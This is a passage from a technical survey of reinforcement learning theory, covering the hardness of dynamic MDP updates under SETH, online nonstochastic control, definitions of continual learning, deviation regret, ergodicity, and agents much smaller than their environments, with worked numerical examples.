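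Papadimitriou and Peng consider an agent that has already solved an MDP with S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps. An adversary then repeatedly changes the MDP, each time picking one action in one state and shifting some probability from one possible next state to another. After each change, the agent must update its estimate of the best return from the starting state. The estimate can be rough, since the agent need only tell whether the optimal return ever reaches H/4 or always stays below H/100. Papadimitriou and Peng don't require a new policy, because a single change can alter the best action almost everywhere and writing out all the new actions would take too long.

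Papadimitriou and Peng proved that each update takes (SAH)^(1−o(1)) time on average, which is nearly proportional to the size of the MDP, unless the *strong exponential time hypothesis* (SETH) is false. For a million states, ten actions and a hundred steps, one changed probability could require something like a billion operations. Adding a new action is much easier, and the time it takes depends on the horizon and the required accuracy but not on the number of states. Unlike a change to an existing action, a new action cannot lower the best return. Papadimitriou and Peng took their result as support for algorithms that start again after enough change has accumulated, though they acknowledged that worst-case results are never conclusive in deep learning.

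The proof turns a question about sets into a series of MDP updates. Given two collections of n small sets, B₁, B₂, … and C₁, C₂, …, the question is whether some C lies entirely inside some B or whether all the overlaps are tiny. In a simplified version of the MDP, the agent picks one of the sets B and lands on a random element of it. It receives a reward of 1 if that element belongs to the current C and 0 otherwise.

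Let B₁ = {1, 2, 3} and B₂ = {4, 5, 6}. If C is {1, 4}, either choice gives an expected reward of 1/3. To replace C with {4, 5}, the adversary redirects element 1 to no reward and element 5 to a reward, which takes two updates. Picking B₂ now gives 2/3, the maximum for a two-element C, so the new C must lie inside B₂. Running through all n sets C takes only slightly more than n updates, because the sets are small. If each update took, say, n^0.9 steps, the agent would answer the question in about n^1.9 steps, but under SETH no algorithm can answer it in much less than n².

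### What remains after the refutation of SETH

SETH concerns formulas such as "(x₁ or y₁) and (not x₁ or y₂) and (x₂ or not y₁)". The *satisfiability* problem, SAT, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every bracketed clause true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible assignments. In k-SAT, each clause has at most k entries. The *exponential time hypothesis* (ETH) is the conjecture that even 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some c above 0. SETH is the conjecture that the number of steps k-SAT requires rises to almost 2ⁿ as k grows.

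Splitting the variables into two halves turns SAT into a problem about pairs. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) illustrates this with the formula above. Each assignment of one half becomes a vector with a 1 for every clause that the assignment doesn't make true. Setting x₁ false and x₂ true gives (1, 0, 0), and setting y₁ true and y₂ false gives (0, 1, 1). No position has a 1 in both vectors, so the two halves together satisfy the formula. Finding such a pair in two lists of N vectors is the *orthogonal vectors* problem (OV). Here N is 2^(n/2), so an algorithm that solved OV in N^1.9 steps would solve SAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps, which SETH rules out. A more elaborate argument of this kind shows that the problem about overlapping sets is hard too.

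In October 2026, an OpenAI model found an algorithm that solves k-SAT, for any fixed k, in

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so ETH is false, and SETH, which implies it, is false as well. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, OpenAI supplied a proof in Lean for a slightly weaker bound, which is also enough, and Anthropic published its own proof soon afterwards.

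Papadimitriou and Peng proved that MDP updates are slow unless SETH is false. SETH is false, so their theorem, though still true, no longer establishes anything about MDPs. This doesn't mean that updates are fast, and nobody has disproved the lower bound on update time. The proof shows how to turn a fast update method into a fast SAT algorithm, but not the reverse, so the new SAT algorithm doesn't speed up updates.

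The refutation hasn't made any computation faster in practice either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the refutation's own parameters to calculate that even the faster of its algorithm's two versions tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with almost 40,000 digits. No computer could store an input that large. This doesn't rescue the theorem, because SETH concerns what happens as formulas grow without limit.

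The obvious candidate to replace that assumption is the conjecture that OV itself takes nearly N² steps. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, confirms that the conjecture is still open. He proves it only for circuits with a fixed number of layers, and for vectors somewhat longer than the conjecture requires. Chen and Williams (2019), in *An Equivalence Class for Orthogonal Vectors*, had already shown that OV is equivalent to finding the pair of vectors with the largest overlap: a substantially faster algorithm for either problem would give one for the other. Papadimitriou and Peng need an approximate version, in which either some C lies inside a B or all overlaps are tiny. Known techniques may well be enough to derive the hardness of this version from that of OV, but nobody appears to have published that theorem.

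Other candidates fit less well. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, recommend returning to the 1990 hypothesis that SAT can't be solved in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for inputs of length L. It has not been refuted, and it preserves many results based on ETH almost unchanged. But it permits an algorithm that takes 2^(0.95n) steps, so it doesn't imply that OV is hard. They also discuss a version of SETH for clauses of unlimited length, which remains open. By the encoding above, this version would make OV hard for long vectors, but the MDP proof needs OV to be hard for short ones. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* derives the hardness of OV from an assumption about a special family of formulas, but the assumption is new and few people have had time to try to refute it.

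The bound is therefore a plausible conjecture, but it has less support than it had in 2023. SETH used to be one of the main reasons for believing that OV is hard. Chukhin notes that the hypothesis that 3SUM (deciding whether three of n numbers add up to zero) takes nearly n² steps was also refuted in October 2026. Decades without a better algorithm have turned out to be weaker evidence that a problem is hard than most researchers thought.

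### Online nonstochastic control

Regret has also changed control theory. The linear-quadratic regulator is optimal if the disturbances are random and average out to zero, and robust control designs for the worst case. In *online nonstochastic control*, which Naman Agarwal, Elad Hazan and colleagues introduced in 2019, the controller adapts to the disturbances that actually occur, without assuming that they follow a statistical pattern or that they will be the worst possible.

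Take the familiar plant with a disturbance w added at each step:

next x = 1.2x + u + w, with cost x² + u².

A controller that knows these coefficients can calculate each disturbance one step later, as the part of the new state that 1.2x + u doesn't explain. A *disturbance-action controller* keeps a fixed stabilising gain and adds a weighted sum of the last few disturbances. With only one of them, the rule is

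u = −0.794x + M × (last w),

where M is a number to be learned.

Suppose a steady wind makes w equal to 1 at every step. With M at 0, the ordinary regulator, x settles at 1.68 and the cost per step is 4.63. The best M is −1.11, which cancels most of the wind before it builds up a deviation and lowers the cost to 0.96. If w instead alternates between 1 and −1, the best M is 0.47, and the cost per step falls from 0.82 to 0.17. If the disturbances are independent and average zero, past values do not help predict the next one, so the best M is 0.

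The controller finds a good M by gradient descent. At each step it calculates how the recent disturbances would have affected the cost under slightly different values of M, then moves M a little in the direction that lowers the cost. This works because the states and actions are linear functions of M, so the cost is a convex function of M, with no false minima where the search could get stuck. The cost need not be convex in the feedback gain, so the method fixes the gain and learns the response to disturbances. The stabilising gain also makes the effect of old choices of M fade quickly, so the controller needs to look back only a limited number of steps.

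For any sequence of bounded disturbances, and for convex costs that may change from step to step, the regret grows roughly as √T. This is static regret, which compares the learner with the best fixed linear feedback controller chosen with all the disturbances known in advance. If a steady wind gives way to an alternating one, the best fixed controller may be a poor compromise, and the bound guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as that compromise.

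The original guarantee also assumes that the dynamics are linear, known and constant, and that the controller measures the full state. Later work allows the controller to estimate unknown but constant dynamics first, in which case the regret grows as T^(2/3). Changing dynamics are harder to handle because a controller that still uses the old model treats its prediction errors as disturbances, like the filter in Doyle's counterexample. The disturbances it calculates then depend on its actions. The theorem compares controllers on the same sequence of disturbances, but a different controller would have produced a different sequence, so the guarantee no longer applies.

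## Arguments for replacing the optimal policy as the goal of learning

Dynamic regret allows the best policy to change from one moment to the next, but it still measures learners against an optimal policy. Several reinforcement learning researchers argue that an optimal policy is the wrong goal for learning in a changing world, though most of them still want agents to pursue reward.

### Learning as finding a solution

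*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel and colleagues, criticises three habits of thought in the field. One is focusing too much on environments. The MDP is a standard mathematical model of an environment, but there is no equally general model of an agent. Q-learning, for instance, is just one algorithm an agent might run. Another is the reward hypothesis, which Abel and colleagues would keep while paying more attention to the axioms behind it.

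Abel and colleagues mainly criticise the "second dogma", the view that learning means finding a solution and then stopping. For example, a backgammon program plays a vast number of games, reaches a high standard and no longer needs to learn. The MDP encourages this view because every finite MDP has an optimal policy that never needs to change. They would rather treat learning as adaptation, in which the agent keeps improving without an endpoint.

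The second dogma describes how researchers work more than how they define their subject. Sutton and Barto already say in their textbook that an agent tries to increase its reward and need never reach the maximum. Abel and colleagues also leave open the hard question of how to judge a learner if there is no solution to compare it with. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* proposes open-ended search for novelty as a second model of adaptation, alongside reward.

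### A definition of never-ending learning

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, call a problem *continual* if the best agents for it never stop learning. To say when an agent has stopped, they first choose an *agent basis*, a set of behaviours that the agent can switch between. For a neural network, the basis might contain one behaviour for every possible setting of the weights. A *learning rule* picks a member of the basis after each new experience. The agent has stopped learning if, after some possible history h, there is a member b of the basis for which

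agent(hh′) = b(hh′) for every possible continuation h′.

In words, the agent behaves like b for ever after. The problem is continual if none of the best agents ever does this.

For example, a machine has two buttons, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives nothing. After each press, there is a 10 per cent chance that the buttons swap rewards, without any signal. The basis contains two behaviours, "always left" and "always right", each of which earns 0.5 per press on average. The best agent presses whichever button held the reward on the previous press, which it can always work out from its latest reward, and earns 0.9 per press on average. The problem is continual because this agent never stops switching between the two behaviours.

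Abel and colleagues ran a larger version with ten grid worlds that shared the same squares but had different walls and rewards. At each step, the current world had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being replaced by another. Across 250 runs, Q-learning with a constant learning rate collected more reward than Q-learning whose learning rate shrank to zero. They call this conclusion unsurprising.

The weak point of the definition is that it depends on the designer's choice of basis. If the designer adds "press whichever button last gave a reward" to the basis of the two-button problem, the best agent is a fixed member of the basis and the problem is no longer continual, although neither the machine nor the agent's behaviour has changed. Abel and colleagues prove that nearly every continual problem stops being one under some other choice of basis. They reply that any definition of learning needs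 an arbitrary reference point, and that in practice memory, computing power and the choice of network narrow the options. That is a fair answer, but it means that "continual" describes a world together with the limits of the agents in it. The definition also still refers to the best agents, so it keeps the idea of a best way of learning even though it gives up a best fixed behaviour.

### Four foundations and their replacements

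*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) argues that the search for an optimal policy is one of four standard practices that support one another, so the other three soon lead anyone who replaces one back to it.

| Standard practice | Objection | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Model the environment as an MDP | Nobody can return the real world to an earlier state | History processes |
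| Produce a fixed policy or value function | A fixed optimum would end learning | Behaviour in response to experience |
| Score agents by their expected sum of rewards | Estimating it requires repeated fresh starts | Hindsight rationality |
| Test agents in episodes | Resets remove the need to keep learning | Benchmarks without resets |

A *history process* gives the probability e(o | h, a) of the next observation o, given the entire history h and the action a. The rules may change, situations may never recur, and the agent may be unable to undo its mistakes. The goal is still a reward that satisfies the five axioms.

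If some moves are irreversible, a high long-run average reward may only show that the agent was lucky enough to end up in a part of the world where rewards are high. Using the long-run average may therefore not remove the need for fresh starts, although it can appear to.

Bowling and Elelimy say little about benchmarks except that the field needs better ones. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2025), in *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, show that even a test without resets can give an agent extra lives if its designers first tune it on full-length runs. Designers of agents for Atari video games commonly run each setting for 200 million frames and report the best one's results over the same number of frames, so they choose the setting after seeing how it performs over a whole lifetime. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement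 Learning Is an Integration Problem*, list ten properties that a lifelong agent should have, including bounded memory, transfer of skills and learning without resets or task labels. They know of no published evaluation in which one agent shows all ten, and they propose a test in a simulated world where the agent has a single uninterrupted life.

### Deviation regret

Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) expanded the proposal into a longer paper with the same title, which turns hindsight rationality into a measure called *deviation regret*. A deviation is a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as "always press right instead". At each point in the agent's actual history, the measure compares the return the agent would expect with the deviation and without it, and then averages the differences:

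ρ = (1/T) Σ { E[Gₜ | deviation, hₜ₋₁] − E[Gₜ | agent, hₜ₋₁] }

Here hₜ₋₁ is the history before step t, and Gₜ is the discounted reward over the next H steps. The sum runs over all T steps. An agent is hindsight rational with respect to a set of deviations if, in the long run, it has no reason to regret failing to apply any one of them.

Take the two-button machine with H = 2 and γ = 0.8. The button that paid last pays on the next press with probability 0.9. It pays on the press after that with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Three policies have these expected returns:

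| Policy | If left paid last | If right paid last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1.556 | 0.244 | 0.90 |
| Always right | 0.244 | 1.556 | 0.90 |
| Whichever paid last | 1.620 | 1.620 | 1.62 |

An agent that always presses left has a deviation regret of 1.62 − 0.90 = 0.72 for not pressing the button that last gave a reward. This deviation is available only if the agent's state records which button that was. If the only deviations in the set are "always left" and "always right", the agent has zero regret even though it learns nothing.

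Elelimy and colleagues write that, without further assumptions about the environment, an agent can have no regret compared with fixed policies only if it keeps learning. This is correct if the guarantee must cover every environment. If the paying button changed only once, after 300 of 1,000 presses, an agent that always presses left would have a regret of 0.4 per press relative to pressing right, with H = 1. On a particular machine, however, whether the agent must keep learning depends on which deviations are included, much as the 2023 definition depends on the basis.

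Elelimy and colleagues argue that an agent can estimate the measure from its own experience if it acts randomly enough, even though the measure seems to require knowing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. They prove that the estimate converges to the true value if every action always has at least some minimum probability. Convergence may be very slow. If an agent presses right one time in ten, it can estimate the return of "always right" over two presses only from stretches in which it pressed right twice, which are one in a hundred. Over ten presses, only one stretch in ten billion can be used.

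Elelimy and colleagues also tested the measure on a simulated swimming robot that never returns to a starting position. The agents used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method that adjusts the policy directly. In all ten runs of 50 million steps, the agent improved at first but failed within about 20 million steps. The researchers saved copies of each network during training and used them as deviations. After the failure, the best saved copy would almost always have earned more than the agent did, so the network was capable of better behaviour. But a saved copy is a fixed policy, and the physics of the simulation doesn't change, so the experiment is evidence of a fault in a learning algorithm more than of a need for endless adaptation.

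### What the measure forgives

Deviation regret evaluates the agent's actions only in the situations it actually met, although a different policy would usually have led it into different ones. Elelimy and colleagues defend this choice with an example of two states. The agent starts in the good state, where staying put gives a reward of 2 per step. Staying in the poor state gives 1 per step, and moving between the states gives −10. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, staying in the good state for ever has a discounted return of 4. An agent in the poor state gets 2 by staying there and −10 + 0.5 × 4 = −8 by going back, so it should stay. Elelimy and colleagues therefore see no point in comparing its later behaviour with never having left the good state, which is no longer possible.

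The example also shows that deviation regret gives little weight to a single mistake with lasting effects. The step out of the good state lost the agent 13, the difference between 4 and −10 + 0.5 × 2. Averaged over a thousand steps, this adds 0.013 to the deviation regret, and the contribution shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, even though the agent earns only half of what it could have earned for the rest of its life. Staying in the poor state adds to the regret only if γ is above 11/12, because only then is the agent better off returning to the good state. Deviation regret therefore can't be the only measure for a machine that can break or hurt someone, since the effect of a single irreversible mistake on the average fades over time.

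Elelimy and colleagues concede that deviation regret does not rank agents. Suppose an agent's first action, taken blindly, decides whether it will play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always chooses rock, or Go against a strong opponent. An average learner that gets rock-paper-scissors will get more reward than a brilliant one that gets Go, so expected return rewards a lucky guess. Deviation regret measures how well each agent adapted to its own game, but the scores of agents that played different games can't be compared. They admit that leaderboards may still have to use expected return.

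Another worry is that an agent could avoid regret by settling somewhere with nothing to learn. The proposed answer is to lengthen the horizon H slowly, so that better opportunities further away eventually count.

### One life and many lives

Expected return is an average over many possible lives, but an agent has only one. When gains and losses multiply, the average can differ greatly from what a typical agent gets. Suppose a player stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin, which multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. Expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player wins about half the time, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical player's wealth therefore changes by a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5 per cent.

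After two rounds the player has 225, 90, 90 or 36. The average is 110.25, although three of the four outcomes are losses. After 100 rounds the expected wealth is about 13,150, but the median is 0.52. Only one player in seven is ahead, and a tiny minority accounts for nearly all of the average.

*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) traces the problem to gains and losses that multiply the player's wealth. If the player instead won 50 or lost 40 each round, regardless of wealth, their average gain over many rounds would be 5 per round, the same as the expected gain. A process is called *ergodic* when its average over time equals its expected value.

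Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, trained PPO on the game and let it choose what fraction of its wealth to stake. With money as the reward, median wealth fell from 100 to 0.00025 over 1,000 rounds. The agent had still learned to increase its expected wealth, since its average over a million games was about 48,000. When they changed the reward to the increase in the logarithm of wealth, the median rose to 5,645. The best stake for that reward is a quarter of current wealth, which makes typical wealth grow by about 0.6 per cent a round.

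Defenders of expected utility use this result in their reply. Von Neumann and Morgenstern never told anyone to maximise expected money, and a player whose utility is the logarithm of wealth declines to stake everything because the expected change in utility is ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 = −0.053. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in a supplement to *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem*, criticise the physicist Ole Peters for using ergodic theory to attack expected utility and, through it, the whole of economics. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) interprets Peters's approach as a recommendation to maximise the growth rate of wealth, an idea older than the ergodic argument for it.

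The two positions differ for other utilities. If utility is the square root of wealth, the best stake is half of one's wealth, and a typical fortune then doesn't grow, because a win and a loss together multiply it by 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Under expected utility theory, this stake is a matter of taste, since such a player values the small chance of a huge fortune. Someone who cares about the almost certain outcome of a single long life has to regard the stake as a mistake.

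Either way, the bet is an argument against using money as the reward, not against maximising the expected sum of rewards. Deviation regret does not avoid the problem, because it also takes expectations. With money as the reward and H = 1, a player who refuses the bet has a regret of 5 per cent of their wealth in each round, relative to staking everything.

The averages can also differ when an agent may be destroyed. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026), a delivery robot can take a safe route that earns 80 points per trip or a faster one that earns 90 but carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction each time. The fast route has the higher expected reward per trip, about 89, but a robot that always takes it will almost surely be destroyed eventually. The classical theory handles this case well if the sum covers the robot's whole working life, rather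 than one trip at a time. The expected total is higher on the safe route from 23 trips onwards.

Baumann and colleagues also prove that the two averages agree in the long run if the MDP is finite, its rules are fixed, and the policy eventually leads from any starting state into the same set of recurring states, which it doesn't visit in a rigid cycle. These conditions can fail if wealth grows without limit, the environment contains traps, or the rules change.

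### Putting the whole history into the state

The strongest defence of the classical view is that no world really lacks fixed rules. If the dynamics depend on time, add the time to the state. Write pₜ(s′ | s, a) for the changing probabilities. In the enlarged problem, action a leads from (s, t) to (s′, t + 1) with probability pₜ(s′ | s, a), and that rule is the same at all times because t is now part of the state. If the changes depend on what happened earlier, let the state be the entire history. It then contains everything about the past that could matter, so the Markov property holds automatically. The Bellman equation becomes

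V(h) = max over a of Σ e(o | h, a) { r(a, o) + γV(hao) }

where the sum runs over the possible observations o, and hao is the history h extended by a and o. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, it still has exactly one solution. With finitely many actions, choosing the best action after every history gives an optimal policy.

A changing world can still have an optimal policy, and Abel and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They define environments as functions of histories, which already covers change over time, and they see no real difference between an agent and a history-dependent policy.

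The larger state sometimes adds almost no difficulty. The designer of a linear-quadratic regulator with a known number of steps left can calculate every gain in advance, because the designer knows the dynamics at every future time. A learner has to discover the dynamics, which is severely difficult when the state is the whole history. A history only gets longer, so no state occurs twice. The two-button machine has four combinations of button and payment per press, which makes about a million histories of ten presses and a trillion of twenty. Q-learning would have a separate entry for each history and would update it at most once, but the proofs that Q-learning converges require the agent to try every action in every state again and again.

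An agent can learn only if different histories have something in common. On the two-button machine, all that matters about a history is which button last gave a reward. Two states are therefore enough, and because both recur constantly, ordinary Q-learning can find the best policy. The machine looked like a changing world only because the description of its state left out which button last gave a reward. If no such short summary of the history exists, or if the agent can't find it, it doesn't help in practice that an optimal policy over histories exists.

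A policy that is optimal over histories can also have dynamic regret that does not shrink with learning. The best policy on the two-button machine earns 0.9 per press. Dynamic regret compares it with an agent that always knows which button pays and so earns 1 per press. The best policy therefore has a dynamic regret of 0.1 per press, however long it learns.

The defence does undermine the idea that learning ends once an agent has an optimal policy. A designer who doesn't know the environment can assign probabilities to a list of possible ones and average over them, which gives another history process. The optimal policy for this process is a fixed rule for learning. An agent following it gathers information whenever doing so raises expected reward, as in dual control, and may continue indefinitely. Such a policy is usually impossible to compute, and it can fail badly if the real environment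 isn't on the list.

Both sides can therefore agree on the mathematics and still disagree about what to build. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) argues that an agent that can use only limited information may benefit from never ceasing to adapt, even in a stationary environment.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, propose that an agent should keep learning if it can't reach an optimal policy with the resources it has and still receives a reward signal after its release. A fixed policy is enough for a draughts program that has solved the game. They accept that regular retraining is a form of continual learning, but object that people decide when it happens. They leave open whether a language model with fixed weights can adapt well enough through its context, the text it is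 currently working on. By the 2023 definition, such a model has stopped learning if the basis consists of weight settings, though its behaviour may keep changing with experience.

Fixed policies have a safety advantage because engineers can test them thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy becomes unsafe as the world changes. This is a reason to monitor fixed policies, but it doesn't show that learning agents are safer, since a test of a learning agent covers only the version tested.

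### Coherence as a second principle

In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) question whether reward is enough to guide an agent. An agent whose state lacks something that matters can improve its situation by rearranging the world, for example by tidying a workspace or writing a note. Skilled Tetris players rotate falling pieces on the screen more often than necessary, because seeing a rotation is easier than imagining it. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that reward explains such actions poorly, because a note brings no reward when the agent writes it and the usual learning rules treat its later effects as noise. They conclude that agents also need a drive towards *coherence*, a good fit between agent and environment.

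To express this mathematically, they replace the real numbers in an agent's value estimates with complex numbers, which have a size and an angle. An estimate normally multiplies a feature of the environment, φ, by a weight, w. With complex numbers the product is

|w| |φ| (cos θ + i sin θ),

where θ is the angle between them. If the sizes are 2 and 3 and the angles match, the product is 6. At 60 degrees it is 3 + 5.2i. The real part is the value the agent tries to increase, and the imaginary part represents its confusion, so resolving confusion raises the value.

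It is unclear why the value should rise. In the standard theory, a value is a prediction of future reward. If the agent will receive 3, aligning the angles changes a correct estimate to double the correct value. Harutyunyan and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal disturbs the Bellman equation, and they leave the algorithms to later work. They report no experiments.

One argument for replacing the optimal policy as the goal is that it can be hard to learn, as a simple case illustrates. An agent without memory sees a digit from 0 to 9 and, 50 steps later, receives a reward of 1 if it enters the same digit. Writing the digit down reduces its reward by 0.01. The agent can expect a reward of 0.99 with the note and 0.1 without it, so using a note maximises expected reward. But this is hard to learn because writing the note helps only if the agent later reads it. If the agent tries each action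 by chance once in a hundred attempts, it combines the two in only one attempt in 10,000, and lucky guesses without a note make the benefit harder to detect.

The difficulty is real, but it lies in finding good behaviour, and the reward still correctly measures which behaviour is good. Harutyunyan and colleagues partly anticipate this reply. They agree that note-taking should end up increasing reward, and deny only that pursuing reward produces it. As evidence, they point out that deep reinforcement learning routinely adds other training objectives, such as ones that help a network represent its state. But designers keep those objectives because they lead to more reward, which makes the objectives tools for maximising it. There would be evidence for a separate principle only if an agent that seeks coherence learned to take notes when an agent with memory and the usual extra objectives, given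 the same experience, did not.

The argument counts against the claim by Silver and colleagues that pursuing reward in a rich world is enough to produce intelligent abilities, because an ability will not appear if no feasible learner can discover it from reward. The argument does not affect Sutton's older hypothesis, which is about what a reward can express.

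## Theory and simulation of agents much smaller than their environment

In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the *big world hypothesis*, which says that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Such an agent can't represent the world fully, and it can't discover or store the best behaviour, so it has to act on approximations and choose what to remember and what to forget. Javed and Sutton proposed that this is normal for agents outside games and laboratories.

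The hypothesis matters here because a world with fixed rules can look like a changing one to an agent too small to represent it. For example, an agent might move through a building with 1,000 numbered rooms. Each room has a lever, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it sets the lever correctly, which means up in some rooms and down in others. The correct positions follow no pattern and never change. The agent sets the lever at every step and stays in a room for 100 steps on average before moving to another at random.

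With 1,000 bits of memory, the agent eventually knows the correct position of every lever and has nothing left to learn. If it has a single bit and permanently stores the answer for one room, it has to guess in all the others and is right only about half the time. It does much better if it uses the bit for whichever room it is in. It guesses on arrival, learns the answer from the reward, and makes no more mistakes until it leaves. It averages half a mistake per visit, so it is right 99.5 per cent of the time. To this agent, the correct position seems to change about every 100 steps, although nothing in the building changes.

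### Tracking and converging

A learner *converges* if its estimates settle on fixed values and *tracks* if it keeps adjusting them to recent experience. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) showed that tracking can beat every converging method even in a stationary environment, although many researchers had assumed that it helps only in changing ones. *Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008) gives detailed results for a simple example of this kind.

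An agent wanders among 20 positions, ten in a black region and ten in a white one. At each step it either moves to a random neighbouring position or looks at the colour of its region. It has to predict the probability y that a look will show black. Its whole memory is one number, w, and its prediction is

y = 1/(1 + e^(−w)).

After each look, the agent adds α(s − y) to w, where s is 1 for black and 0 for white, and α is the learning rate. Its loss is −ln y if it sees black and −ln(1 − y) if it sees white, so confident mistakes produce large losses.

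The agent spends half its time in each region, so the best fixed prediction is 0.5, with a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, per look. Suppose instead the agent tracks with α = 4, starting from w = 0. One look at black raises w to 2 and the prediction to 0.88, and a second raises the prediction to 0.92. Each further look at black then gives a loss of less than 0.1. When the agent crosses into the white region, its first look gives a loss of about 2.6 but also lowers the prediction to 0.23. Tracking is worth the occasional large loss because the agent usually stays in one region for several looks.

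Koop averaged the loss over 30 runs for each of three frequencies of looking:

| Chance of looking at each step | Best learning rate tested | Loss when tracking | Loss of the best fixed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The advantage shrinks as the agent looks less often, because it may have wandered into the other region since its last look. If the colours were independent coin tosses, tracking would make the predictions worse. Tracking also does worse than the fixed prediction if the learning rate is very high, because w moves so far in one direction that the agent needs many looks to bring it back.

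The learned parameter w also serves as the agent's memory of what it has just seen. The rule that updates w never changes, so if w counts as part of the agent's state, the tracking agent is following a fixed policy. A converging learner with a separate memory for the last colour could do about as well, and Koop grants that an agent with a large enough model of the positions could solve the task. The experiment shows that an agent with very little memory should use it to track the present. Whether that counts as learning depends on the choice of basis, as it did in the definition of continual reinforcement learning.

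The same idea worked in Go, whose rules never change either. On a 5 × 5 board, Koop compared two versions of a program that evaluates positions by local patterns of stones. One learned a single set of weights for all positions. The other started every game untrained and learned during play by simulating continuations from the current position. This second, tracking version won most of the games with less total learning time, and a program that combined long-term and short-term weights was stronger than either alone. Go has far too many positions to store, so this is better evidence than the coloured regions. However, the program could simulate the game exactly, and an agent in a big world can't simulate its surroundings that way.

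### What a small memory should hold

*Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2020) studies a small learner that can be in only M memory states. One of N possible hypotheses is true throughout. The learner receives an endless series of independent noisy signals, whose order carries no information, and guesses the true hypothesis after each one. Leung calls the world small if N/M is small and big otherwise, which expresses Savage's distinction as a ratio.

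The case of two hypotheses goes back to Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover in 1970. Suppose each signal points to the true hypothesis with probability 0.7. A learner that can count signals eventually becomes certain. With two memory states, no learner can do better in the long run than repeat the latest signal, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Their formula limits long-run accuracy to about 84 per cent with three memory states and 93 per cent with four.

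With more hypotheses, the learner has to ration its memory. Leung proves that its long-run results approach those of an ideal Bayesian as N/M goes to zero, but that in big worlds the best learner may never guess some hypotheses, whatever the evidence. This can be optimal even if all the hypotheses are equally likely and equally easy to recognise. A small memory is therefore not enough to make tracking worthwhile. Tracking works in the building and the coloured regions because the next moment usually resembles the last one. Where it doesn't, a small learner may do better to ignore part of the world.

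In the 2023 version of *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar and colleagues measure the limit in bits. The agent's internal state may carry at most C bits of information about its history, and the agent should earn as much reward as it can within that limit. For prediction problems, they prove that the useful information an agent lacks, compared with one that remembers everything, is the sum of *forgetting*, which is information the agent held and then lost, and *implasticity*, which is information the agent failed to take in when it arrived. The one-bit agent in the building suffers only from forgetting, while an agent that stored the first lever and then never changed its memory would suffer only from implasticity. When memory is full, reducing one kind of loss tends to increase the other, so an agent that forgets may be making the best use of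 its memory.

### Agents that build their own state

Another approach replaces the state of the environment with an *agent state*, a short summary of the agent's history. After each step, the agent computes a new summary from the old one, its latest action and its latest observation. In 2022 Shi Dong, Benjamin Van Roy and Zhengyuan Zhou analysed an optimistic form of Q-learning that uses these summaries and favours actions the agent has rarely tried. They proved that the learning time depends on the number of agent states and on how long it takes to evaluate the best policy the agent can represent, but not on the complexity of the environment. However, the agent is left with a permanent loss of reward. This loss is at most a constant times the *distortion*, a measure of how much the agent loses by treating different histories as the same.

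On the two-button machine, for example, an agent with only one internal state cannot distinguish between histories, so it averages a reward of 0.5 per press however long it learns. An agent that recorded which button last gave a reward could average 0.9.

Dong and colleagues take the summary rule as given, whereas Velicheti, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Adaptive Agent Design*, let the agent search for a good one. The agent first collects data by exploring. For each candidate rule, it runs Q-learning on the summaries the rule produces from these data, tests the resulting policy in the real environment, and uses the score to choose the next candidate.

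For any candidate rule for summarising the past, the Q-learning step provably converges, even if the environment depends on its whole history. The learned values are correct for a simplified environment made of averages, so the policy may still be poor in the real one. Part of the shortfall comes from deliberately softening the choice between actions. This accounts for at most τ ln |A|/(1 − γ), where τ is the amount of softening and |A| is the number of actions. With τ at 0.01, three actions and γ at 0.9, the bound is 0.11. The rest comes from what the summary leaves out, and it has no general bound. If the environment is a partially observable MDP, a search by small steps approaches a rule that no small change improves. For rules that blend a fixed list of basic ones, a global search approaches the best blend.

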